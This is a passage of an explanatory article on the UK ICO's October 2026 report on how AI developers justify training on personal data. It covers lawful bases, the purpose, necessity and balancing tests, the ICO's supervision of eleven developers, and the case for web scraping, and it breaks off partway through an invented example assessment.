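# The UK ICO's October 2026 Report on Legitimate Interests Assessments for AI Training Data

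## What is a legitimate interests assessment, and why does training an AI model need one?

On 8 October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on how the developers of the largest AI models use personal data. Ten developers had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The changes followed two years of scrutiny, and the ICO is monitoring whether the companies deliver, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026).

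Jameson's *Mind the gap* lists five topics on which the ICO set out what it expects of developers: transparency, lawful basis, people's rights over their data, personal data inside models, and special category data (sensitive information such as health or religion, which needs a further legal condition). Lawful basis comes first because a company that trains on personal data without one breaks the law, however well it handles everything else.

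A legitimate interests assessment (LIA) is the document in which an organisation works out whether it may use people's data for its own purposes without asking them first. Most developers who train AI models on text from the web have no other realistic way to make their use of people's data lawful.

### How personal data gets into training

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. Much of that data comes from web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. Scraping the open web collects a lot of personal data, which is any information relating to a living person who is identified or can be identified. For example, a village fun run's results page contains personal data if it lists names, age groups and finishing times, and so does a forum thread in which someone with a recognisable username complains about a landlord. The European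 Data Protection Board (EDPB) is the body of EU data protection regulators. Its consultation draft, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), describes scraping as large-scale processing that often happens without the knowledge of the people concerned.

Developers can also license data. SCL's *ICO responds to consultation series on generative AI* (2024) gives the ICO's example of publishers who collect personal data directly from people and then license it transparently. A company that runs a chatbot or a social network already holds what its users have typed, posted and uploaded. The ICO had dealt with such companies before its October report. Its *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) attributes changes to generative AI products at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta to the regulator's engagement, including halts to data processing until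 the organisations involved could meet their legal obligations.

The legal duties begin well before a chatbot repeats anyone's address. "Processing" in the UK GDPR, the UK's general data protection law, means practically anything one can do with personal data. When a scraper copies the fun run page, that is collection. Keeping the copy on a server is storage, and sorting it into a dataset is organisation. The EDPB names all of these, along with retrieval, as operations that bring scraping under the EU's version of the law, from which the UK's descends. Filtering counts too. A program that strips out phone numbers has to read the phone numbers first, and by then the developer has already collected and stored them. (Filtering is still worth doing. It reduces the effect on people, which matters later in the assessment.)

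The controller must justify all this processing. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is responsible for using it lawfully. The EDPB wants a case-by-case analysis of each organisation's part in the collection, because paying another firm to do the scraping doesn't determine who the controller is.

### The seven lawful bases

Article 6 of the UK GDPR contains seven lawful bases, and at least one must apply whenever an organisation handles personal data. The ICO's *A guide to lawful basis* ranks none of them above the others, and the right one depends on the purpose and on the organisation's relationship with the person whose data it handles. The table's last column applies each basis to a commercial developer training a general-purpose model on scraped pages.

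| Lawful basis | What it covers | Fit with scraped training data |
|---|---|---|
| Consent, 6(1)(a) | A specific use to which the person has clearly agreed | Poor: the developer has no contact with most of the people |
| Contract, 6(1)(b) | Use necessary for a contract with the person, or for steps they requested before one | Poor: there is usually no contract |
| Legal obligation, 6(1)(c) | Use necessary to comply with the law | None: no law obliges a company to train a model |
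| Vital interests, 6(1)(d) | Use necessary to protect someone's life | None |
| Public task, 6(1)(e) | Use necessary for official functions, or a public-interest task, with a clear basis in law | None for an ordinary company |
| Recognised legitimate interest, 6(1)(ea) | Use necessary for one of five pre-approved purposes | None for general-purpose training |
| Legitimate interests, 6(1)(f) | Use necessary for the interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's interests override them | Possible, if the developer passes three tests |

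Asking for consent is impractical. To ask the runners on the results page, a developer would have to identify and contact them, which means gathering more personal data than it started with, and then do the same for everyone else on the web. A more fundamental problem is that consent gives people continuing control, including the right to change their minds. The ICO suggests that, before choosing a basis, an organisation ask whether it could stop using the data at any time on request. A developer can delete a page from its dataset, but removing what a finished model learned from that page is much harder.

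A developer also cannot try consent first and keep legitimate interests in reserve. The ICO's guide gives the example of a company that relied on a customer's consent and wanted to switch to legitimate interests when the customer withdrew it. The company must stop processing the data, because it had led the customer to believe there was a choice. The ICO regards the switch as inherently unfair even if legitimate interests would have been a valid basis from the beginning.

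Contract looks more promising for a developer's own users, who have accepted terms of service. But the processing must be necessary for that contract, and the ICO judges necessity objectively against the stated purpose, regardless of how an organisation has chosen to run its business. A chatbot has to process a question to answer it, but it is hard to see why the company would also need to train a later model on the conversation. Consent is more workable for these users because the company can ask them, but they cannot consent on behalf of other people they write about, such as a sister or ex-husband.

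That leaves legitimate interests. The ICO consulted on generative AI in 2024, and its *Information Commissioner’s Office response to the consultation series on generative AI* is its main earlier statement on the subject. Privacy Laws & Business' *The ICO’s consultation on generative AI* reports that developers can rely on legitimate interests to scrape the web for training, but face difficulties in the assessment. The position in the EU is much the same, and Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* notes that UK and EU regulators both see legitimate interests as the main lawful basis for generative AI.

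Legitimate interests is still an awkward fit for AI training. The ICO's *Legitimate interests*, its short guidance for all organisations, recommends this basis mainly where people would reasonably expect the use and the effect on their privacy is minimal. It advises against it where people don't understand what is happening to their data and wouldn't expect it. Someone who entered a fun run in 2014, for example, would not have expected their data to help train a chatbot. Developers rely on legitimate interests largely because the other bases are worse, which helps explain why the ICO still holds, as Stan reported, that current training practices make it hard for developers to comply with the law.

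### The three tests

Article 6(1)(f) sets three conditions, and a controller must meet all of them. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest; the processing must be necessary for that interest; and the interest must not be overridden by the interests, rights and freedoms of the person whose data is processed, "in particular where the data subject is a child". The ICO calls these the purpose test, the necessity test and the balancing test.

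Suppose a shopkeeper keeps losing bottles of whisky and wants to put up a camera.

The purpose test requires the shopkeeper to establish what they are trying to achieve and whether it is legitimate. Stopping theft is plainly legitimate. Commercial interests qualify, and so do fairly trivial ones, although a trivial interest is easier to override later. The ICO's more detailed guidance, *How do we apply legitimate interests in practice?*, tells controllers to be as specific as they can. The shopkeeper can compare a camera with other ways of stopping theft from the spirits shelf, but "running a better shop" is too vague to allow such a comparison.

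The UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, mentions three purposes as potential legitimate interests: direct marketing, the security of IT systems, and transfers within a corporate group for internal administration. The ICO revised its guidance in March 2026 to reflect this. According to A&O Shearman's *New And Updated UK Guidance On Recognised Legitimate Interest, General Legitimate Interest* (2026), the revision lets organisations assume that these purposes pass the first test, but the balancing test still applies. Training an AI model is not one of the three, so a developer has to show from scratch that its interest is legitimate.

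Under the second test, necessity, the shopkeeper must consider whether the camera would reduce theft and whether something less intrusive, such as a locked cabinet, would work as well. The case for a camera is stronger if the shopkeeper has tried a cabinet and thieves have started stealing other goods instead. A microphone that records customers' conversations would fail the test because it wouldn't help reduce theft. The ICO requires the use to be a targeted and proportionate way of achieving the purpose. It doesn't have to be indispensable, but being useful or standard practice isn't enough. If a controller's only objection to the alternatives is that they don't suit its business model, the ICO says it should return to the first test and define its purpose better.

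The balancing test then weighs the shopkeeper's interest against the interests of everyone who walks past the camera. The controller must consider what people would reasonably expect. The ICO treats this as an objective test, based on what a reasonable person would expect in the circumstances rather than what a particular customer thinks. The controller should also consider how sensitive the data is, how likely and how severe any harm would be, and what safeguards would reduce it. Shoppers expect cameras over the spirits, particularly if there is a sign at the door. Deleting the footage after a few weeks and pointing the camera away from the pavement also help. The same camera in a changing room would fail the test, even though the shopkeeper's interest in catching thieves is the same.

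This balance can go against people even when the processing may harm them. In one of the ICO's worked examples, a company sends details of an employee's alleged misconduct to outside lawyers, whose advice may contribute to the serious harm of dismissal. The company may still rely on legitimate interests because employees would expect an employer to take legal advice, the lawyers owe a duty of confidentiality, and good advice makes an arbitrary dismissal less likely. Much of that reasoning depends on an existing relationship between the company and the person. A developer that scrapes the web has no relationship with most of the people whose data it collects, so it needs other reasons to justify the collection.

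### What the assessment records, and when

The term "legitimate interests assessment" (LIA) does not appear in the UK GDPR. The ICO says the law does not require an LIA, but that organisations should do one anyway. The law does require the controller to satisfy the three tests and, under the accountability principle, to be able to demonstrate that it has done so. A company with no LIA has not automatically broken the law, but it will have trouble proving that it complied.

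An LIA has no set form, though the ICO offers a template. It should address each of the three tests and record the outcome and all the relevant factors, including those that count against the controller's conclusion. These unfavourable factors matter most to anyone reviewing the document later, because an assessment that lists only favourable points is poor evidence that the controller weighed both sides. The shopkeeper might need a page, but a foundation model developer, with many sources of data and millions of people affected, should need much more.

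The controller should do the LIA before it starts using the data. For a developer, that means before the first crawl, because collecting data counts as processing it. An assessment written shortly before the model's release comes too late to decide whether the scraping had a lawful basis. The ICO also expects controllers to keep the LIA under review and update it when the purpose, nature or context of the use changes significantly. Adding users' private chats to a dataset of public web pages would surely be such a change.

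If a social network collected users' holiday photographs in 2012 so that friends could see them, training a model on those photographs is a new purpose. The network must identify a lawful basis for the training and, in most cases, show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. The ICO recommends a new LIA to help with this.

An organisation must tell people in its privacy information that it relies on legitimate interests and what those interests are. People have a right to object, and the organisation must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If no lawful basis ever applied, the processing was unlawful and people can ask the organisation to erase their data.

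### How it differs from an impact assessment

Organisations often confuse the LIA with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which also describes a purpose, identifies risks and considers safeguards. An organisation should do an LIA whenever it wants to rely on legitimate interests, even if the plan raises no obvious concerns. It must do a DPIA whenever its use of data is likely to result in a high risk to people, whichever lawful basis it relies on.

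A DPIA is also more demanding than an LIA. It covers the processing from start to finish, and the law sets minimum requirements for its content and process, whereas the ICO describes an LIA as a "light-touch risk assessment". If a DPIA identifies a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce to an acceptable level, the organisation must consult the ICO before it starts the processing. An LIA carries no such duty, but if it identifies a potential high risk, the organisation must then carry out a DPIA.

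The ICO accepts a DPIA in place of an LIA, provided it shows how legitimate interests applies. A developer scraping at the scale of the web will probably need a DPIA, because the EDPB sees particular risks in large-scale collection that people don't know about. But even a thorough DPIA does not replace the three tests, because a company could reduce every risk it found and still be unable to show convincingly that it needed the data.

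### Could a developer skip the balancing test?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a lawful basis called "recognised legitimate interest", which, unlike the similarly named "legitimate interests" basis, requires no balancing test. The Act received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and the relevant provisions came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). Parliament has, in effect, already done the balancing for certain purposes by approving them in advance. A controller that relies on one of these purposes must still show that its use of the data is necessary, tell people about it and allow them to object.

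For a developer this would be very attractive, since the balancing test is where scraped data causes the most discomfort. The ICO's *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026), published on 23 March, sets out the five conditions in Annex 1 of the UK GDPR, and training an AI model is not among them. Each is narrow:

- The public task disclosure condition lets an organisation share data with another body that has requested it for its official functions. It could cover a developer's reply to such a request, but not the developer's own training.
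- The national security, public security and defence condition covers processing necessary for those ends.
- The emergencies condition is for events that threaten serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or the security of the UK, such as extreme weather, pandemics and terrorism.
- The crime condition covers preventing, detecting and investigating crime, including fraud and money laundering.
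- The safeguarding condition covers protecting children and at-risk adults from harm or neglect.

The shopkeeper could use the crime condition for the whisky camera and drop the balancing test, although footage of an actual theft may need a further condition because it concerns a criminal offence. The shopkeeper does not have to switch, because the ICO allows organisations already relying on legitimate interests for such a purpose to continue doing so.

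Some specialised AI training might also qualify. A bank that builds a model solely to spot fraudulent payments, using its own transaction records, could at least argue that the training is necessary to detect crime. The guidance does not discuss that case, and the bank would still have to show that it could not reasonably do the job with less data. The argument does not work for a general-purpose model. Someone may later use such a model to catch fraudsters, but its developer copied the fun run results to build a product that writes emails, code and poems, and collecting them was not necessary for detecting crime. Freeths' *ICO publishes new guidance on recognised legitimate interests* calls the new basis "limited and prescriptive", which seems right. Ministers can add conditions to Annex 1 by regulations, but unless they add one for AI training, a developer of a general-purpose model has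 to carry out the balancing test.

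## How did the ICO choose and examine the developers?

The ICO consulted the public in 2024 on how data protection law applies to generative AI, and in 2025 it set up a programme to supervise individual developers. Its October 2026 report, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development: our work to create regulatory certainty*, draws on both. The ICO takes legal positions in the report that apply to the whole industry, and describes what ten companies changed or promised to change.

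### From consultation to supervision

In April 2023 the ICO published questions for developers and deployers of generative AI to ask themselves. (A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own products or work.) In January 2024 it launched a consultation in five parts, and for each part it published an initial analysis and a position for people to comment on. The parts dealt with:

- the lawful basis for scraping the web to train models
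- purpose limitation, the rule that an organisation must specify why it collects data and cannot reuse the data for something incompatible
- the accuracy of training data and of what models produce
- how to build people's data rights into models
- which companies in an AI supply chain are controllers

The ICO received more than 200 responses and published its conclusions on 12 December 2024. It refined its positions on scraping and individual rights and left the other three largely unchanged. In a blog post published the same day, *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people how you're using their information* (2024), the ICO complained of "a serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, and said the responses showed that this was damaging public trust in AI.

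A consultation is a poor way to find out what companies do. Respondents will tell a regulator what they think of its legal position, but few will volunteer that their own LIA is thin, and outsiders mostly can't know whether it is. If developers were as secretive as the ICO believed, it had to question them directly.

The ICO supervises foundation model developers as part of its AI and biometrics strategy, which also covers police use of facial recognition and automated decisions in recruitment. Stan dates the programme to 2025 but also writes of "two years of scrutiny". The ICO's own dates fit a 2025 start better. Its *ICO response to government on safe AI-powered innovation* (2026) confirms that the strategy was launched in June 2025, sixteen months before the report. The longer figure makes sense if it includes earlier work, such as the end of the consultation and the ICO's dealings with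 Meta and LinkedIn in 2024 over training on users' posts.

The examination was well under way by March 2026, when the ICO wrote in its *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) that it was "currently engaging with 11 major AI foundation model developers" and would publish further legal positions in the coming months. The ICO published them about seven months later.

The Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary had also written jointly to the ICO in January 2026, asking for a plan to enable safe AI-powered innovation that would build on its earlier commitments on economic growth. The ICO replied on 29 May with plans that included a code of practice on AI and guidance on AI agents. Supervising an industry and helping it grow don't have to conflict, since a developer that knows what the regulator wants in an LIA can write a better one. But a regulator with both jobs has some reason to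 prefer agreed changes to long legal disputes, and the ICO announced agreed changes in October.

The ICO published the report on 8 October 2026. The same day, it opened a six-week call for evidence on how organisations manage the data protection risks of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. The call closed on 20 November.

### The eleven developers

DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) points out that many AI tools run on a fairly small number of foundation models. A regulator can therefore affect a great many products by supervising a few companies. For example, a housing association that adds a chatbot to its website for tenants' repair questions can decide what happens to their messages, but it has no say over whose forum posts the model's developer scraped two years earlier and probably couldn't find out.

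The ICO chose 11 developers. According to Stan, the criteria were the risk of breaking the rules, UK market share and the use of higher-risk training data.

Market share is an imperfect guide to the effects of training because it reflects how many people use a company's products. An LIA for scraped data mostly concerns people who appear in the data, and they may never have used the product. In January 2026 the ICO cited an estimate that 18 million people in the UK use AI, and the people whose details appear on the web surely outnumber them. A developer with few British customers may have copied as much of the British web as Google has. The criterion on training data partly makes up for this, though Stan does not explain what the ICO counts as higher risk. Children's posts and private messages would be obvious candidates.

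Market share probably explains why the ICO chose Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It is less likely to explain the choice of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, or Stability AI, a London company that makes image generators. DeepSeek is Chinese and lets anyone download its models. Ten of the 11 developers made or promised changes.

Mistral, the best-known French developer, and China's Alibaba are not on the list, but their absence doesn't mean the ICO approves of their practices. The ICO picked companies partly for the risk they posed, so the results can't be used to estimate how common a failing is among developers in general.

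The eleventh developer was Elon Musk's xAI. The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. The law firm Taylor Wessing dates the investigation to 3 February 2026. The ICO still counted 11 developers in its March update, so either the pause came later or the ICO kept counting xAI after pausing its supervision. The pause makes practical sense because supervision works best when a company is frank about its weaknesses, and a company under investigation has good reason not to be. xAI may still face closer examination than the other developers, since the ICO is looking at whether it had a lawful basis at all, according to RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X's data processing regarding Grok AI*.

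### What the examination involved

In its March update, the ICO said it was "building evidence" about the developers' approaches to compliance and "seeking assurances" about the steps they were taking to reduce harm. The October wording is similar. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that the ICO "monitored and engaged with" developers to scrutinise their approaches and drive improvements.

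In the March update, the ICO says it has audited police forces that use facial recognition, and it has published executive summaries of its audits of the South Wales, Gwent, Essex and Leicestershire forces. It does not describe its work with AI developers as an audit. This may mean that it examined the developers in less depth, although the ICO does not say so.

*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists what the ICO requires of developers that train on personal data. They must identify a lawful basis, provide meaningful transparency, let people exercise their rights, and show that they have safeguards that "materially reduce risk". The ICO presumably questioned the companies on all four points, but the article does not reproduce any questions.

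The best evidence that the ICO looked at LIAs is Apple's promise, reported by Privacy Laws & Business, to add details to its LIA about its purposes for processing training data, its safety measures and its exclusion filters. The ICO probably could not have obtained such a specific promise without reading the document or questioning Apple closely about it. Such scrutiny is useful because companies have no duty to publish their LIAs and outsiders rarely see one. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the ICO read the LIAs of all ten developers, or whether it saw full documents or summaries.

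Reading an LIA is also different from testing its claims. If a developer writes that a filter removes phone numbers and home addresses before training, the ICO could accept the statement, ask to see the developer's test results, or run the filter on a sample of scraped pages and count how many addresses get through. Only the last option checks the claim without relying on the developer.

Neither the March update nor the coverage by DIGIT, Poireault, Stan and Privacy Laws & Business mentions any such test. In October, the ICO warned that people can extract training data from models, including passwords and email signatures. According to Poireault, the ICO was referring to reports it was seeing, not to its own experiments. The ICO did commission research into the types, scale and severity of harm across a foundation model's whole life. That general research could help it decide what to ask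 a developer, but it doesn't establish whether a particular company's filter works.

Working from the companies' own evidence is defensible. Under the accountability principle, the ICO is entitled to ask companies for proof instead of gathering it itself. Checking a training dataset independently would also take skilled staff, a lot of computing power and access to material that developers guard closely. But an "assurance" could be anything from a detailed technical report to a reassuring letter, and it is unclear from the accounts which the ICO accepted.

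It is also unclear whether the developers could have refused. In the March update, the ICO wrote that organisations took part in its recruitment work "on a voluntary basis", but it did not use that phrase about foundation models. The omission is weak evidence that the developers were compelled. The ICO has legal powers to demand information, but none of these accounts mentions it using them on the ten companies. In October it promised to continue working with developers that "engage constructively", which suggests that the companies cooperated. They most likely did so because they knew the ICO could compel them if they didn't.

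Other gaps make the companies hard to compare. The ICO's March update and the October coverage do not explain how the regulator weighed its selection criteria, whether it asked every developer the same questions, or when it began and finished examining each one. They also don't give each developer a score or an overall verdict. A company that made many commitments may have had the worst practices or been the most candid about them.

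### What the report covers

Two of the report's five topics continue parts of the 2024 consultation.

| Topic | Main question | Place in the 2024 consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What must developers tell people about training on their data? | No part of its own, but the ICO's main complaint at the end |
| Lawful basis | How can a developer justify using personal data for training? | One of the five parts, for scraped data |
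| Individual rights | How can people get access to their data, object to its use or have it erased? | One of the five parts |
| Models and personal data | Can a finished model itself contain personal data? | No part of its own |
| Special category data | How can a developer use sensitive data lawfully? | No part of its own |

The ICO covered purpose limitation, accuracy and the division of responsibility between companies separately in 2024, but none of them is among its five topics in 2026. It wrote in March that its new positions would build on the areas in the consultation, so a developer still needs the 2024 response for those subjects. Purpose also comes up under lawful basis, in the purpose test.

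On each of these topics, the ICO sets expectations and reports commitments. An expectation is what the ICO thinks a developer should do to comply with the law, and is relevant to any company that trains a generative model on personal data, including Mistral, Alibaba and small start-ups. A commitment is a change that a named developer told the ICO it had made or would make. Apple's promise to expand its LIA does not bind other developers, but it gives any developer whose LIA omits its filters a good idea of what the ICO would ask it to add.

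## What must a developer show about its purpose and its need for personal data?

Like Apple, Anthropic has said more about its purposes. In its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, it now explains the distinct purposes for which it processes personal data as it develops a model, according to Privacy Laws & Business.

Both changes concern the purpose test. The ICO applied this test and the necessity test to scraped training data in its *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024).

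### How specific the purpose has to be

During the consultation, developers and some law firms regularly told the ICO that they were pursuing a commercial interest, a benefit to society, or both. Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative by default and that any innovation is good for society. Civil society groups and the creative industries disagreed, citing harms such as a lack of transparency and people's inability to exercise their rights.

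Even if generative AI benefits society, that doesn't show that a particular developer needs a particular set of web pages, because the same argument would apply to any model trained on any data. The law firm EM Law (2026) reads the ICO's position as ruling out broad statements about advancing AI technology or bettering society through innovation. In the firm's view, a developer must identify precisely what the model is for and why the categories of personal data it collects are relevant to that purpose.

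"Developing AI" is too vague a purpose, for the same reason that the shopkeeper's "running a better shop" is. Developers train spam filters on emails, dictation programs on recordings of speech, and chatbots on almost any text. If the purpose is just to develop AI, all this material is relevant, and nobody can tell which parts the developer could do without.

A more useful statement would cover what the model should be able to do, who will use it and how the developer expects to benefit. EM Law lists several questions that the ICO suggests organisations ask themselves, including what would happen if the processing could not go ahead. That question is awkward for a developer because the answer depends on how much of the data would be left out. There might be no model without any scraped pages, but it would almost certainly be just as good without the fun run results.

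A commercial purpose can be easier to defend than a noble one. If a company says it wants to sell a writing assistant, its motive is believable, and a reviewer can check whether the data would improve the assistant. If a company says it is training a chatbot to advance medicine, it has to explain how data unrelated to medicine, such as a forum thread about a landlord, would help.

A narrow purpose is easy for a reviewer to test, but it justifies collecting much less data than a broad one. If a developer says it only wants to summarise business documents, it will struggle to explain why it scraped teenagers' conversations about football. Developers of general-purpose models therefore have a reason to keep their purposes vague. The ICO has a reason to push back, because a vague purpose gives a reviewer little to test.

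### Whether the interest is legitimate

An interest must also be lawful. Many respondents from the creative industries argued that scraping their work infringes copyright under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, so the processing has no lawful basis under data protection law.

The ICO agrees that processing that breaches another law, such as intellectual property law, is also unlawful under data protection law. But it will not decide whether a developer has infringed copyright, because that is outside its remit. A court's ruling on copyright could therefore make a developer's processing unlawful even if its LIA was excellent.

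A few respondents relied on court cases about search engines, since search companies and AI developers both begin by crawling the web. The ICO doubts that the reasoning in those cases applies to generative AI. A search engine indexes and ranks information, while a generative model synthesises it into something new. People can also ask a search engine to remove a result about them, but AI developers' current practices make a similar request difficult. A company that runs both a search engine and a chatbot might use one crawl for both, but it would need to justify each purpose separately.

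### Purposes for different stages of development

Developers usually train a foundation model in stages. In pre-training, the core model learns from a vast amount of data. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts it with more data, which can also contain personal data. The developer may also use data for safety work, such as checking whether the model gives out people's home addresses.

Under the ICO's 2024 position on purpose limitation, training a model and building an application with it are separate purposes. Anthropic's new privacy policy suggests that the ICO also wants developers to distinguish between purposes within their own work. It is unclear from the coverage whether every stage needs its own purpose.

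It makes sense to separate two stages whenever the developer would give different reasons for needing the data in each. For example, it might pre-train a model on forum threads to teach it how people write, and later fine-tune it on users' conversations to teach it which answers people find helpful. The conversations come from different people, who may have told the chatbot things they wouldn't post on a forum. The alternatives also differ, because the developer could pay people to write sample conversations for fine-tuning but couldn't commission enough text for pre-training.

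Safety work needs the same scrutiny, partly because "safety" can seem a good reason to keep almost any data. To test whether a model gives out addresses, a developer could put invented addresses in the training data and try to extract them. It might still need real addresses to find out what the model learned from the web, but it would need far fewer than for training, and only during the test. An LIA that simply lists "safety" alongside "training" would not show this difference.

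The three tests allow a developer to cover all these purposes in one document, but each purpose must pass them separately. A developer with a good reason for pre-training still needs a good reason to keep users' chats.

### Uses the developer cannot foresee

A foundation model is designed to be adaptable, so its developer can't list everything people will do with it. But when the developer starts collecting data, it knows roughly which languages and tasks it is aiming for, whether it plans to sell to businesses or the public, and which uses it intends to forbid. It can use those facts to state a reasonably specific purpose without predicting every product.

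A developer has far more control over its model if customers can use it only through the developer's own service, where the developer can see how they use it and cut off those who break the rules. If anyone can download the model, as with DeepSeek's models, the developer's statement of purpose is a less reliable guide to how the model will be used.

Some developers use licences and terms of use to keep other organisations' use of their models within the law. The ICO will give them credit for this only if they can show that the documents contain effective data protection requirements and that those organisations comply with them. Showing compliance must be very hard for developers of downloadable models, because they may not know who has a copy.

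A developer also can't use its statement of purpose to justify a new use in advance. A developer that collected data for a writing assistant would have to revisit its LIA before using the data to train a tool that assesses job applicants.

### The ICO's 2024 position on scraping

In January 2024 the ICO's initial view was that most generative AI training probably required the volume and kind of data that scraping provides. It asked for opinions on this and warned that a developer would fail the necessity test if it could reasonably achieve its purpose without scraping.

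The ICO received 77 responses on this topic from organisations and 16 from members of the public. The creative industries sent 18, more than any other sector, and the technology sector sent eight. Developers said they could not train generative models without scraped data. Many of the creative businesses replied that developers could license datasets directly from publishers, so scraping could not pass the necessity test.

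The ICO was originally willing to presume that most developers needed to scrape data. In December 2024, after its consultation, it moved closer to the creative industries' position and expected each developer "to evidence why other available methods for data collection are not suitable".

The ICO had heard only that other methods might be feasible, and it did not decide that developers could manage without scraping. It planned to keep discussing with developers and researchers how far those methods could replace scraped data. HCR Law's *ICO guidance on generative AI key findings and implications* summarises the requirement as having no alternative sources of data, which is stricter than what the ICO wrote. Every developer would fail that test because licensed datasets exist, but the ICO's wording lets a developer pass if it shows that those datasets would not meet its needs.

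In May 2026, EM Law said the ICO's position seemed unchanged and predicted that the necessity test would become increasingly difficult to meet. The October report does not appear to have relaxed the test, and Privacy Laws & Business mentions no retreat from the ICO's 2024 position. But neither of the changes that publication describes, at Apple and Anthropic, is a justification of scraping itself, so it is unclear how hard the ICO pressed developers on whether they needed to scrape.

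In October, the ICO also said it was raising with the government the difficulty of complying, which it called "these boundaries of the law". Developers may hope that this leads to a more lenient law, but the necessity test is unchanged for now.

The ICO also expects privacy-enhancing technologies and technical safeguards to mature, which could improve privacy without making AI systems less useful. That would make the necessity test harder for developers to pass. A developer that rejected synthetic data in 2024 because it was not good enough can't keep relying on that conclusion when the technology improves.

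### Could developers use something other than scraped data?

Developers gave the ICO two reasons for scraping. They said that a generative model needs more text than they can get any other way, and that large and diverse datasets help models perform well and avoid bias and inaccuracy.

The argument from variety is better than the argument from quantity, because any large enough source could supply quantity. A model trained only on books and newspapers would have few examples of how people ask for help with a boiler or argue about a parking fine. But this argument only supports using a varied selection of pages, since after a certain point another million pages of the same sort add very little variety.

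The ICO gave licensed data more weight than any other alternative. In its example, publishers deal directly with people, so those people have at least a chance of knowing what happens to their data. Many licensed datasets would not have this advantage. A newspaper archive is full of defendants, witnesses and neighbours who never dealt with the publisher, and they will know no more about a developer that pays for the archive than about one that scrapes it. Licensing such an archive may solve the copyright problem but does much less for privacy.

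The usual objection to licensing is the price. The ICO's wording allows for this to some extent, because the ICO asks whether a developer could "reasonably" achieve its purpose in another way, but the developer's business model alone is not enough. A start-up may have a fair case that it can't afford a national newspaper's archive. That case is much weaker for a company that spends billions of pounds on data centres, so it may be weakest for the developers with the largest crawls.

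Synthetic data is text that a model has generated, often to train another model. Various respondents mentioned it, and in 2024 the ICO considered it an open question how far developers could rely on it for large amounts of training data. It can reduce how often developers use real people's details, since a made-up conversation between a tenant and a landlord need not involve a real tenant. However, the model that writes the conversation has usually learned from scraped pages, so the use of synthetic data doesn't show that scraping was unnecessary. Synthetic data can also repeat personal data that the first model memorised.

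EM Law adds two alternatives, anonymised data and narrower or curated datasets. Free text is difficult to anonymise because someone can often recognise a person from the details that remain. A narrower crawl is more promising because a developer can exclude sites with a lot of personal data and little useful language before it collects anything. EM Law thinks necessity is harder to demonstrate when scraping is larger and more indiscriminate.

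A developer can test these alternatives before a large crawl. It could train several small models on equal amounts of text, one from licensed sources only, one from a mix of licensed and synthetic text, and one that includes scraped pages, then compare them on the tasks in its statement of purpose. Developers already train small models to decide which data to use, so many of them should have such results. These results are much better evidence than a bare statement that models need the web, though they are not conclusive, because a difference between small models may shrink or grow in larger ones.

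If the developer's stated purpose is to build the most capable model possible, any page that even slightly improves the model's score on any task will look necessary, so the necessity test can't exclude anything. The ICO requires processing to be targeted and proportionate, which is hard to reconcile with a purpose that has no upper limit. A purpose of matching competitors' models has a similar flaw if the competitors also scrape, because each company could cite the others to justify its own crawl.

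On balance, the developers' argument is reasonable for a general-purpose chatbot that has to understand informal language, and weak for a specialised model. It can justify scraping part of the web, but not every page a crawler can reach.

### Does the model need the personal data on those pages?

Even if a developer shows that it needs forum threads, it has not shown that it needs the usernames. Similarly, the shopkeeper had a good reason to use a camera but no good reason to use a microphone.

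Many developers told the ICO that they did not intend to process personal data and that any processing was incidental. The ICO replied that data protection law applies whether or not the processing is intentional. The developers' argument also weakens their case on necessity, because it is hard to claim that they need data they did not intend to process.

Developers' best response is that they need the pages and can't separate the personal data from them. This is fairly convincing for names in ordinary sentences, because a program can miss names or mistake them for other words, and removing too many would leave the text hard to follow. The argument is weaker for data that is easier to remove, and it is unconvincing for phone numbers and email addresses, which have regular formats that software can find quite easily.

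Some personal data is also useful in itself, since people expect a chatbot to know who the prime minister is. A model also has to learn how people write about one another, for instance that "she" in one sentence refers to the sister in the sentence before. But it could learn the grammar just as well if the developer replaced the sister's name with an invented one. In principle, a developer could keep the names of public figures and replace everyone else's. Deciding who counts as a public figure across billions of pages would be difficult, and software would certainly make mistakes.

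Developers can also overestimate what their filters remove. The ICO found that many organisations concentrate on "personally identifiable information", a narrower term than "personal data" in UK law. Suppose a filter deletes a phone number from the landlord thread but leaves the tenant's username, street name and a description of the tenant's dog. A neighbour could still identify the tenant, so the thread contains personal data and the developer has to explain why it needs that data.

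Since filtering comes after collection, only the decision not to visit a site prevents the developer from collecting the data on it.

### An invented example

Pellworth is an imaginary company that wants to train a chatbot on a crawl of the web. Its first draft reads:

> Our purpose in using publicly available data is to advance AI technology for the benefit of society. Web scraping is necessary because language models need huge amounts of data, which only the web can supply. All leading developers scrape the web. We do not look for personal data, and any we collect is incidental.

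After some tests, whose results are also invented, the company rewrites it:

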